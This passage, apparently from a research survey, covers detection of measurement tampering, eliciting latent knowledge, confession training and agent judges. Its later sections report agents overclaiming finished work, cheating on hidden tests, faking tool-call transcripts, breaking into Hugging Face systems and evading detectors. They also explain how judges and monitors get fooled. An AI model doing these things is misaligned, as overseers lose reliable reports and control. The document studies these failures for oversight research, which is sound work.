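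*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) is closer to the original proposals. It trains a language model under a range of evaluators, from weak to strong, and tells the model which kind it faces. At deployment, the model would be asked to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The paper bases its case partly on earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right.

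The center's prize judges had considered a similar idea in 2022, in which a reporter learns from a series of increasingly careful human judges, $H(1), H(2),\dots,H(N)$, and then extrapolates. They saw two ways it could fail. First, the reporter might learn to imitate some better judge, $H(M)$, who still misses certain tricks. Labeling each example with its judge's number makes that less likely, because the reporter must then also reproduce the weaker judges' mistakes. Second, the reporter may learn only what the data look like for each number. If asked for a judge far beyond $N$, it would then predict data that the training process could never have produced.

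## Experiments on detecting faked measurements

The counterexamples to reporter training describe ways a network could fail. To find out whether real networks fail in these ways, researchers need examples where they know whether the evidence is fake and can hide the answer from the method they are testing. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built four such datasets for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Their scores are out of date because they come from language models with only 350 million to 7 billion parameters, but later tests still use much the same design.

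Measurement tampering here means manipulating several measurements to suggest a good result that didn't happen. It is observation tampering in which the evidence is a few yes-or-no readings.

### Trusted and untrusted examples

Each example has a text, several readings and a label that records the outcome. The trusted set contains simple examples whose readings all match the outcome. The untrusted set is larger and more varied. If every reading of an untrusted example is positive, either the outcome occurred (a real positive) or something faked the readings (a fake positive). A detection method gets the texts, the readings and the set each example belongs to, but not the outcomes of untrusted examples.

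Developers could end up with data like this by training an agent first to imitate human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. During the imitation stage, people understand what the agent is doing and can rule out tampering, but they may no longer be able to after reinforcement learning has changed its behavior.

The diamond dataset represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, a list with a diamond in it. Code labeled "protector" and code labeled "robber" then change the vault, and the program prints three readings: the highest shine of any object inside, the highest hardness, and a text description of the contents. A reading is positive if it matches what a diamond would produce.

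| What the code does | Diamond | Shine | Hardness | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber takes the diamond | Gone | − | − | − |
| The protector adds shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass | Safe | + | + | + |
| The protector adds a hard rock, and the robber takes the diamond | Gone | − | + | − |
| The same, but the protector also rewrites the other two readings | Gone | + | + | + |

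In the last row, the rock is as hard as a diamond, so the protector doesn't need to fake the hardness reading. It replaces the shine function with one that always returns 5, a diamond's value, and replaces the description with a fixed text that mentions a diamond. The readings are the same as in the second row, and only the code above them shows the difference.

Roger and colleagues generated the programs from 29 easy templates, which never lead to a fake positive, and 76 hard ones. The 5,000 trusted programs use only easy templates. The 20,000 untrusted programs consist of 8,000 real positives, 2,000 fake positives, 7,000 with no positive reading and 3,000 with both positive and negative readings.

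Some programs keep the diamond safe but also contain a trick that would have made a reading positive even if the diamond were missing. A method that detects diamonds would approve these programs, while one that detects tampering would reject them. Roger and colleagues left such programs out of the test because either method would remove the reason to tamper.

A method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. This score, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

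### Stories, edited texts and small programs

The other three datasets apply the same structure to different material.

| Dataset | Text | Readings | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | A story about an AI's plan to earn a set profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank, and in the transaction records | The AI builds a copy of the bank's website and imitates the bank's staff on the phone |
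| Text properties | A passage and a list of editing rules, each with a condition | Whether the edited passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other rules add all three, although the condition of the last rule doesn't hold |
| Function correctness | A small program and five to ten tests | The result of each test | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first one and passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

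In the stories, GPT-4 wrote the plans and decided what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there. To make the task harder, some honest plans involve hacking other companies for profit, so a method can't rely on criminal vocabulary alone. In other stories, outsiders try to make a successful AI look as if it had failed.

The function dataset is closest to a problem developers already had. Its fakes involve no interference, since a wrong function passes only because its tests have a gap. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, that would count as gaming, not tampering.

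### How the detection methods work

Most of the methods start with a language model trained to predict the readings from the text, as the vault's predictor does. They then train a probe, which computes a score from a weighted sum of the model's internal values at the point where the model predicts whether all the readings will be positive.

Roger and colleagues used simple baselines for comparison. One is to train a model on the trusted examples alone, where positive readings and good outcomes always coincide, and hope that it learns to recognize the outcome. Another uses the ordinary prediction model and treats low confidence as a sign of fakery, since a trick might fail. For the ceiling, they trained a probe on the hidden outcomes. The more elaborate methods are these:

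- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses the untrusted examples whose readings disagree, such as the vault with only a rock in it. The probe learns to distinguish them from trusted examples and then scores the examples whose readings are all positive. It works if a flawless fake resembles a botched one inside the network.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, so the labels are crude. The hope is that the fakes look less like trusted cases than the real ones do.
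- *Probing after concept erasure* finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates all-positive examples from the rest, and removes it. A new probe then learns the outcome from the trusted examples. Real and fake positives have the same readings, so the readings can't help to separate them.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* keeps training the network to predict each reading, but trains its overall "all positive" answer only on trusted examples and on untrusted ones with at least one negative reading. The network therefore never learns to connect a successful trick with that overall answer.

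### Scores in 2023

On the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. These methods and concept erasure all beat the baselines. It is unclear how close they came to the ceiling, because the results section puts them well below it but the summary table has them nearly matching it.

On the stories, the ceiling was almost perfect. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best method but fell far short of this. Dirtiness probing and concept erasure did somewhat worse, and exclusion fine-tuning didn't work. Some baselines scored well below 0.5, which means that they tended to rank the fakes above the real measurements. Only the evidence and dirtiness probes beat the baselines on the edited texts, and no method beat them on the function dataset.

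The models were also worst at predicting the readings on the last two datasets, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.84, compared with more than 0.9 on the diamonds and stories. If a model can't predict tampering, it has no knowledge of the tampering to extract.

Rejecting examples by their score still requires a cutoff. Roger and colleagues modeled the scores of the all-positive diamond programs as two overlapping bell curves and, without using any labeled fakes, chose a cutoff meant to let 5 percent of the fakes through. The actual figures were 3.8 percent for the evidence probe and 3.5 percent for the dirtiness probe.

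Such a cutoff also rejects honest work. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that catches 95 percent of fakes will reject about a third of the real positives. In the vault, that would cut approval for guarding the diamond from 80 to 54 percent and approval for covering the lens from 99 to 5 percent. Guarding would then be a much better plan, as long as the picture used in the vault is a typical fake.

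### When the probe learns what the overseer will notice

Roger and colleagues built a variant of the story dataset in which each text states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. This makes the evidence probe's training task very easy, and the probe failed to detect tampering. It had apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence rather than whether tampering had occurred. When a fake is flawless, the auditor finds nothing, so the probe indicates no tampering.

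This is a small, measured counterpart of the human simulator, and it appeared because the network already represented the overseer's view. Training the whole model from scratch on the same labels worked much better in some versions, with scores of 0.90 to 0.95. The variant is artificial because real plans don't include a statement of whether they will be discovered, but a capable planner that reasons about its overseers would represent that information anyway.

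### Why faked measurements might be easier to detect

Roger and colleagues think measurement tampering may be easier to detect than other things a model knows, for two reasons. First, failed tampering tends to leave evidence. If a system hacks only one of two cameras, their videos disagree, whereas a failed attempt to guard a diamond usually just loses the diamond. Second, genuine readings agree for the same reason in simple and complicated cases, because a diamond produced them all, while faked readings agree only because each one was tampered with.

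This helps to explain the scores, because the text and function datasets lack botched fakes. A wrong program often passes some tests and fails others without anyone trying to deceive, so mixed results aren't a sign of tampering. Roger and colleagues say they don't know whether their methods failed on these datasets because the methods are weak or because the datasets don't resemble real tampering.

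The argument is weaker when an outsider attempts the tampering. If a burglar tries to hack the cameras and the AI protects them, the situation contains the same hints of tampering as if the burglar had succeeded, so the detector would penalize the AI for doing its job.

It also assumes that designers can find several measurements that would be reliable if nobody interfered with them. A power plant is a favorable case, because its owners can measure the electricity it delivers and would want to know if the AI had hacked the meters. Roger and colleagues consider AI alignment research an unfavorable case, because people may be unable to break success down into concrete results they can check within about a week. A commenter on their LessWrong post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, argues that nobody can construct robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks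 people want AI systems to do. If that is right, these methods would work for fewer tasks than the paper suggests.

This work appears to have lost momentum at Redwood. In *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform*, Daniels-Koch asked why Redwood had stopped working on measurement tampering and related ideas. One guess was that it had come to prefer "control", or limiting the harm that an untrustworthy AI can do. This is an outsider's impression, and it doesn't show that the methods had failed.

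### Probes trained on easy questions

In a related experiment, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network still represents the right answer after being trained to give a wrong one. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and trained eight base models on each, making 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly if the name Alice appears in the question and follow a faulty rule if the name Bob appears. When checking sums, for example, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

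Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob's. The easy questions stand for cases that people can check, and the hard ones for cases that people can't check and in which the model's answer isn't reliable.

The training questions can't distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the model's output, just as they can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Only Bob's questions can distinguish the two probes.

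The best probe mostly learned what was true. It compares the network's internal values after the same question with a "true" answer and with a "false" one. On Bob's hard questions, it scored an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob and 0.87 for one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions, so it recovered about 75 percent of the gap between those two. When the probes didn't also have to work on harder questions, the best method recovered 89 percent.

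The choice of layer matters a lot. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while some on later layers tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its training task as at any other layer. This rule worked here, but a designer who can't check the hard questions would have to assume that it carries over.

They also tried probes that need no labels and look only for a feature that flips when a statement is negated. Such probes can also train on the hard questions, but training on all the questions made them worse. Contrast-consistent search, for example, recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on easy questions and 15 percent when trained on all of them.

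Results also varied by subject. On a set of science questions, the best probe recovered only 40 percent of the gap. For Mistral 7B, one of the base models, varying the wording of the questions reduced the average recovery across methods from 63 to 41 percent.

### Looking for abnormal activations

A designer can check whether the network is working in its usual way instead of trying to extract the answer from it. The Alignment Research Center wanted to do this by finding the reason for the network's normal predictions and checking whether that reason still applied. Mallen and colleagues used a much cruder method. They recorded the probes' outputs on every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and measured how far each new question was from the distribution's center. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

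That number was partly an artifact, because the models saw only one trustworthy name and a detector could do well by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the test with 16 names for each character. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with names the detectors had never seen. For the detector they compared directly, the change made the task easier on only one dataset and often made it much harder.

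They also distinguished two situations. In one, developers have collected unlabeled examples during use and can improve the detector as problems occur. In the other, developers have only the trusted examples and need to catch the first abnormal case. The table shows the AUROC of the best detector in each situation, averaged over datasets.

| What the detector can learn from | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
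|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples and unlabeled test examples | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Trusted examples only | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The detectors' results varied by subject, which the averages don't show. On every arithmetic task, at least one detector separated the two characters almost perfectly in both models. On the other subjects, Llama's detectors often did little better than guessing. Some of those failures are uninformative, because Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. But it had learned to do so for questions about city populations, and the best detector still scored only 0.58 on those.

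Combining detectors didn't help either. Methods that used the network's internal values in very different ways gave almost the same pattern of results, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors that measured how much each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, but simply adding them to the others didn't improve detection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would require better detectors and better tests.

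The results were worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues point out that earlier work on a different kind of anomaly found the opposite.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a more direct approach, an early proof-of-concept method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts.

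GPT-5 Thinking first answers a request as usual, and a separate message then asks it for a confession. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, this is a structured report on how well the model followed explicit and implicit instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that OpenAI used confession training 25 percent of the time, in place of ordinary training on the task.

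The research paper, also titled *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, specifies that the reward for a confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer. Suppose a model has faked an answer that earns a reward of 1 as long as nobody notices. If a single score covered both the answer and the confession, the model would lose that reward by admitting the fake. With separate scores, the model keeps the 1, and confessing affects only the confession's score.

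Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge of confessions accepts a true admission 95 percent of the time and a false denial 60 percent of the time. Admitting the shortcut then earns an average reward of 0.95 and denying it earns 0.60, so honesty earns more even though the judge misses most false denials. Denial would earn more only if the judge were more likely to accept a false denial than a true admission. The paper assumes the opposite, that surfacing misbehavior is the "path of least resistance", and reports some support for this assumption, especially for egregious misbehavior.

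The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that had to write sentences with set numbers of words. Instead of counting the words, it added figures such as "(12)" after each sentence, many of them wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the required counts. In stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it 4.4 percent of the time.

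OpenAI also trained the model against a weak judge of its main answers. The model got better at fooling that judge, while its confessions became more accurate. This is the most relevant result for a modeled human judge because it suggests that a model can report honestly even as the evidence it describes gets worse. But the result comes from one company's tests of its own model, and the support is weakest for subtle shortcuts, which a judge of confessions would also find hardest to check.

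Confessions diagnose misbehavior but don't prevent it. If training rejected every answer whose confession admitted a shortcut, the confession would again affect the answer's reward, and the model would have a reason to hide shortcuts. Similarly, if the vault's owners reject every plan that comes with an admission, a search for the most approved plan will favor plans whose predicted confession admits nothing.

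### Constructed fakes and optimization pressure

In most of these tests, nothing had a reason to escape detection.

| Test | Source of the false evidence or answers | Selection for escaping detection |
|---|---|---|
| Four tampering datasets | Code templates and texts, many of them written by GPT-4 | None |
| Quirky models, 2023 and 2025 | Training on a faulty rule that a name triggers | None |
| Confessions | Shortcuts the model took itself | The answers were trained to pass a weak judge, but the confessions were rewarded for honesty |

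Roger and colleagues state that they applied no optimization pressure against their detectors. The diamond programs are also less natural than they look. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords with random letters, the models predicted the readings almost as well. The models were mostly using patterns that had little to do with understanding code, and a detector may depend on such patterns too.

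These numbers would change if the agent searched for approved plans. The detector above lets 5 percent of fakes through. If each fake the vault can devise has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. With 100 fakes, it is more than 99 percent. If the search includes the detector's score, approval for covering the lens returns to 99 percent. Approval for guarding the diamond remains at 54 percent, because the detector still rejects a third of honest work. In practice, fakes resemble one another, so their chances of passing aren't independent and the vault would need more attempts than this.

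Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to evade its detector in a similar way. Training a network against a probe on its own internal values may be harder to exploit, but none of these experiments tested that.

Optimization would also weaken the method that did best in 2023. Probing for evidence of tampering uses botched fakes as training data, and an agent penalized during training for visible tampering will produce fewer of them. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to replace them. People could stage partial tampering themselves, which should be feasible even where they couldn't produce a complete fake. Developers could also train a copy of the model with a weaker penalty for inconsistent readings and let it tamper in a test environment where that does little harm.

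## Language models that judge agents from their records

In everyday use, the modeled human judge is usually a language model. It reads what an agent leaves behind, such as its final report, a transcript of its session, screenshots or changed files, and decides whether the agent did the task. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe how developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and supply rewards for reinforcement learning. They write the basic form as

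$$\hat y = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the material under judgment, $C$ is the context that comes with it, such as a list of criteria, and $\hat y$ is the verdict. A change in a database affects the verdict only if it leaves a trace in $x$ or $C$.

Developers check such a judge against human verdicts or known outcomes. The simplest measure, the rate of agreement, can be misleading. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) analyzes 9,876 customer-service sessions, of which 8,146 succeeded, so a judge that approved every session would be right 82 percent of the time and catch no failures. Agreement with human verdicts also hides mistakes that the judge shares with the people it imitates, such as those of the raters misled by trained models.

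### Which inputs the agent controls

The harness that runs an agent also stores its commands and their results. A judge can therefore receive three kinds of input:

| Who produces the input | Examples | How it can mislead the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes it | Final report, stated reasoning, progress updates, comments in code | It can contain a false sentence or leave something out |
| The agent can affect it | Files, database entries, web pages, screenshots, results of tests that the agent may edit | It can accurately show something the agent arranged |
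| The harness records it | Commands and their results, which files the agent opened, results of tests the agent can't reach | It can miss what matters, or the agent can find a way to alter it |

A transcript mixes the harness's record of each command with the agent's remarks about it, and the record itself can contain the agent's words. If the agent writes a program that prints "all tests passed", the harness correctly records that output, but the record gives the judge no evidence that the tests passed.

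*Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that a language model's verdict can change with the agent's account of its work even when the record of its actions stays the same. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that an agent's report of its own progress is useful for diagnosis but unsafe as the sole authority when trusted events from the running software provide the same information. In one setup that relied on the agent to mark its progress, missing markers ended 22.7 percent of sessions, and premature claims of completion ended 1.6 percent.

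### Claims of work that agents did not do

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with the harness's records. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files for each task fit in every model's context window, so no agent had to skip any. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

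A file counted as opened if any line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. Another language model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files. Each task contained planted defects, which show whether the skipped files mattered.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
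|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped a file and said that the review was incomplete | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped a file and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped a file and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

The reports misled the reader in 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was unfinished. The prompts asked every agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so agents that did not disclose a gap also broke a reporting rule.

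In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helpers that do part of the main agent's job. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the report hid the gap in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because smaller collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between developers.

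Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one claim about the agent's work that its records contradicted or didn't support in 162 of the reports (37 percent). They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent hadn't run a test.

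They also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, and 69 percent of these overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, an agent said it had repaired a database's missing tables, but its repair code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The user found out when they restarted the server and got the same errors. Resolving such a case took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. The study includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it provides little information about false claims that users believed.

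Advani compared agents' closing statements with the state of a database. Among failed sessions, agents claimed success in 45 percent of airline cases, 48 percent of retail cases and 3 percent of telecom support cases. The simulated telecom customer could also check the state of the system, which may have discouraged false claims, but one domain with 15 false claims isn't enough to rule out other explanations. In a second collection, in which agents used personal apps such as email and payments, agents reported "success" in 76 percent of the failures that had an explicit status report. The models in that collection date from 2024 or earlier.

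Developers also report the problem in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (documents released with a model) for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it observed in coding work.

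The percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. Yang and colleagues counted reports with any unfaithful claim, Smyth and colleagues counted misleading reports among incomplete reviews, and Advani counted false claims among failures. None of these studies estimates how often agents wrongly report that they are done across all the work people give them.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. One is that graders can't distinguish finished work from a convincing summary, so they reward the summary. OpenAI similarly explained false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6 percent of incomplete runs. The other explanation is that the training tasks were easy enough that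 the models always did what they reported. If so, training couldn't distinguish a model that aimed to finish from one that aimed to report finishing, and the difference would appear only when finishing became laborious.

### How often judges accept the claims

Advani asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to separate false successes from real ones in agent sessions, using five sets of instructions. The best combination of model and instructions reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the full specification of what the agent should have achieved didn't help. On the personal-app tasks, where the models saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, the best score was 0.54.

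The judges did worse than guessing when they compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both cases, but the judges were consistently more confident of failure when the agent admitted it. An agent trained on such verdicts would learn to stop admitting failure, much as the assistant in the CUDA example learned to discard its error messages.

Advani then trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in a session. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen. If people can review only one session in ten, they will see 72 percent of the false successes when a classifier picks the sessions, against 13 percent when the best language model does. However, half of the sessions the classifier picks are false alarms. The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of their domain. When trained on airline sessions and tested on retail ones, or the reverse,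 they reached an AUROC of at most 0.70.

These catch rates determine whether an agent gains by falsely claiming to have finished. Suppose work accepted as finished earns a reward of 1, admitting unfinished work earns 0.3, and a detected false claim earns 0. A false claim then earns more on average than an admission unless the judge catches at least 70 percent of false claims. The classifier would barely reach that rate, and the language model would fall far short. A classifier that relies on wording would also lose accuracy once training rewarded agents for changing their wording.

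The judges in that study are old by the standards of late 2026. Yang and colleagues built a detector with a narrower job on a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. It divides a report into checkable claims and compares each with the record of what the agent did beforehand. On 419 real reports it reached a macro-F1 of 93 percent. F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and macro-F1 averages this over faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it had the same records but was simply asked whether it could find unfaithful claims.

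Part of the improvement must come from asking a different question. Advani's judges had to decide whether the agent did the task, whereas the detector only has to decide whether the record supports the report. An agent can pass the detector by accurately reporting bad work, so a judge that uses it still needs to assess the work. The researchers also labeled the reports by reading the same kind of records, and left a claim unresolved if the records couldn't settle it. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the detector works when the record itself is false.

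In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated, and Smyth and colleagues cite its findings. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of fake tool calls. Faking tool calls is observation tampering in the strict sense, and it targets the input that a careful judge would trust most. The count doesn't measure how often a fake entry would have changed a verdict.

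Simulated training environments have a related weakness because a model writes the tool results. Yang and colleagues mention Qwen-AgentWorld, where the model that simulated the environment learned to add assurances of success to the results it predicted. Judges scored its predictions higher, although they were no more accurate.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator must decide what to do with a run in which the agent got a good score by breaking the rules. METR (2026) often faced this decision when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

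METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Task length is the time a human would need, not the time the agent runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

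METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depends on how METR counts these runs:

| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
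|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the figures differ. Of ten long tasks, a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator discards those four runs. These rates place tasks of this length beyond the model's time horizon, well within it and exactly at it, respectively.

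Each method assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes it would never have succeeded, and counting them as successes assumes it always would have. Discarding them assumes it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly on the hardest tasks. Discarding them also left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks.

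All three methods also depend on how well METR detects cheating. A cheating run that METR misses counts as an honest success in every row of the table and raises even the lowest estimate, while an honest run mistaken for cheating lowers that estimate. Detection errors matter more when developers use a judge's verdicts for training, because a missed case also reinforces the cheating.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

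METR was somewhat reassured by how overt the cheating was, since it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If later models showed much less of this behavior, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. A lower cheating rate is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator has some other reason to trust its detector.

### Judges that check files and system state

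You and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that a judge with a fixed record may lack. One is the state of things outside the text, such as the contents of a database. The other is facts that the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. A judge that gathers its own evidence works in a loop. If $F_t$ stands for its findings so far, $c_t$ for its next check and $r(c_t)$ for the result, each round updates the findings:

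$$F_{t+1}=u(F_t,\,c_t,\,r(c_t))$$

The judge may use earlier results to choose its next check, and it bases its verdict on the findings it has when it stops. For example, when judging the flight-booking agent, it can search the airline's database before deciding. You et al. examined 34 judges that use tools and found that they most often ran code or searched for information.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *AJ-Bench* on 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, or office software. Judges with tools and access to the environment still made many mistakes, but their average F1 was 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than that of judges that only read the record. For budget reasons, Shi and colleagues tried only two models as evidence-gathering judges, a small version of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

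For the file, database and office tasks, Shi and colleagues replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment and let the judge examine the result instead of the computer the agent had used. Nothing the agent says about its work can affect this copy. But the copy is only as accurate as the list of actions, and the method needs tasks that turn out the same way each time, so they excluded those with unstable results.

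Gathering evidence doesn't help on every task. You et al. compared five judges that carry out explicit checks with three ordinary reasoning models trained to score answers. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the best of the five scored 66.7 percent, about the same as the ordinary models' 64.6 to 67.7 percent, while the other four scored between 44.8 and 51.9 percent. Such benchmarks ask which of two finished answers is better, so a judge has little outside evidence to find. The systems also used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

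### Judges that create test situations

Sometimes the evidence a judge needs doesn't exist yet. If nobody insults a game character, no record shows how the character handles insults. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the judge into a simulated household as one of five family members. For each of 32 criteria, the judge planned a situation and brought it about by talking and acting like any other character. For example, to test whether a character keeps its word, the judge might ask it to fetch a coffee and watch whether it does. The judge could look up other characters' roles and memories, but could change the world only through its own character's actions.

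| | Reads a finished log | Searches a finished log with tools | Creates situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria with enough evidence for a verdict | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Agreement with human labels | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Human-labeled passes it identified | 64% | 51% | 82% |
| Human-labeled failures it identified | 8% | 32% | 60% |

All three judges used the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the same definitions of pass and fail, so the differences between them come from the evidence. Searching the log more thoroughly barely helped, because the relevant event usually hadn't occurred. An undecided criterion counted as a disagreement, which explains some of the gap in the second row. Even the best judge missed 40 percent of the failures, and all three did badly at judging whether characters remembered earlier events.

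Ryu and colleagues warn that a test can give away its answer. For example, if the judge reminds a character of its promise, the test no longer shows whether the character would have remembered it. Their system therefore rejects tests in which the judge suggests the right behavior or carries it out itself. They recommend the method for behavior that appears only when something provokes it, and prefer direct measurement when a task has a clear numerical result.

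### What the extra evidence costs, and what still passes through the agent

The situation-creating judge took about 21 minutes to evaluate 32 criteria in parallel, while a human designer took about 60. But a judge that supplies rewards during training may have to score a very large number of runs. You et al. warn that delays add up when each check depends on the one before, which limits the use of such judges in training. Errors can add up too, since a judge may investigate the wrong claim or misread a result and then build on the mistake.

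Access to the environment also creates new risks. A judge that only reads a report can be wrong but can't break anything, while one that opens files and runs programs may cause side effects. The material it examines may also contain text that instructs it to do something else, an attack known as prompt injection. You and colleagues recommend limiting what a judge may do and sending cases that it can't safely resolve to a person. In a causal influence diagram, the agent has some influence over a judge that reads its files during the investigation. Freezing the judge's weights keeps the agent from changing the judge permanently, but a file can still affect what the judge does next.

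How much the agent can still influence depends on what the judge checks:

| What the judge does | What the agent no longer controls | What still passes through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the report with the harness's log | Whether a false statement about its actions goes unchecked | The choice of actions, and the log itself if the agent can alter it |
| Inspects files or a database | The description of the final state | The state, which the agent may have arranged to look right |
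| Repeats the recorded actions elsewhere | Anything it did to the original computer without leaving a record | The list of actions |
| Runs new tests on the work | Which tests the judge uses | The work under test |
| Creates a situation and watches | Which situations arise | How the agent behaves when it suspects a test |

The checks in the last two rows are the hardest to fake, because the agent has to prepare for something it hasn't seen. A program that passes enough unfamiliar tests comes close to doing its job. But an agent judged on its behavior over time can pass such tests without doing the job, if it recognizes them and behaves well only while they last.
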